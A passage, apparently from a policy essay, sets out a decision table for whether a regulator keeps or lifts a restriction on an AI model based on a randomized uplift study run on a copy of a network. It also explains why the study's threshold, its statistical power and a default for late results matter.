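| Study | Randomly assign such people to work with or without the model on a copy of the network |
| Date | Four months after the restriction begins |
| Success rises by more than an agreed amount | Keep the restriction until better safeguards pass the same test |
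| Success rises by less than that | Lift the restriction |
| No usable result by the date | Follow a default that the regulator has already published |
| The developer releases a much more capable model | Repeat the test |

The regulator should set the agreed amount before the study begins, when nobody knows which conclusion it will support. The study must also be large enough to detect an increase of that size. Otherwise, it could find no clear difference, and the developer could present that as evidence of safety.

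The default for a missing result matters because studies often run late. At a 20% chance of danger in the original example, keeping the rule after the first year loses 7 units and lifting it loses an expected 14, so the rule should stay. At 5%, lifting it loses an expected 3.5 units, so the rule should end. The default also affects whether the evidence arrives, because a developer that expects the restriction to lapse has a reason to let the study run late.
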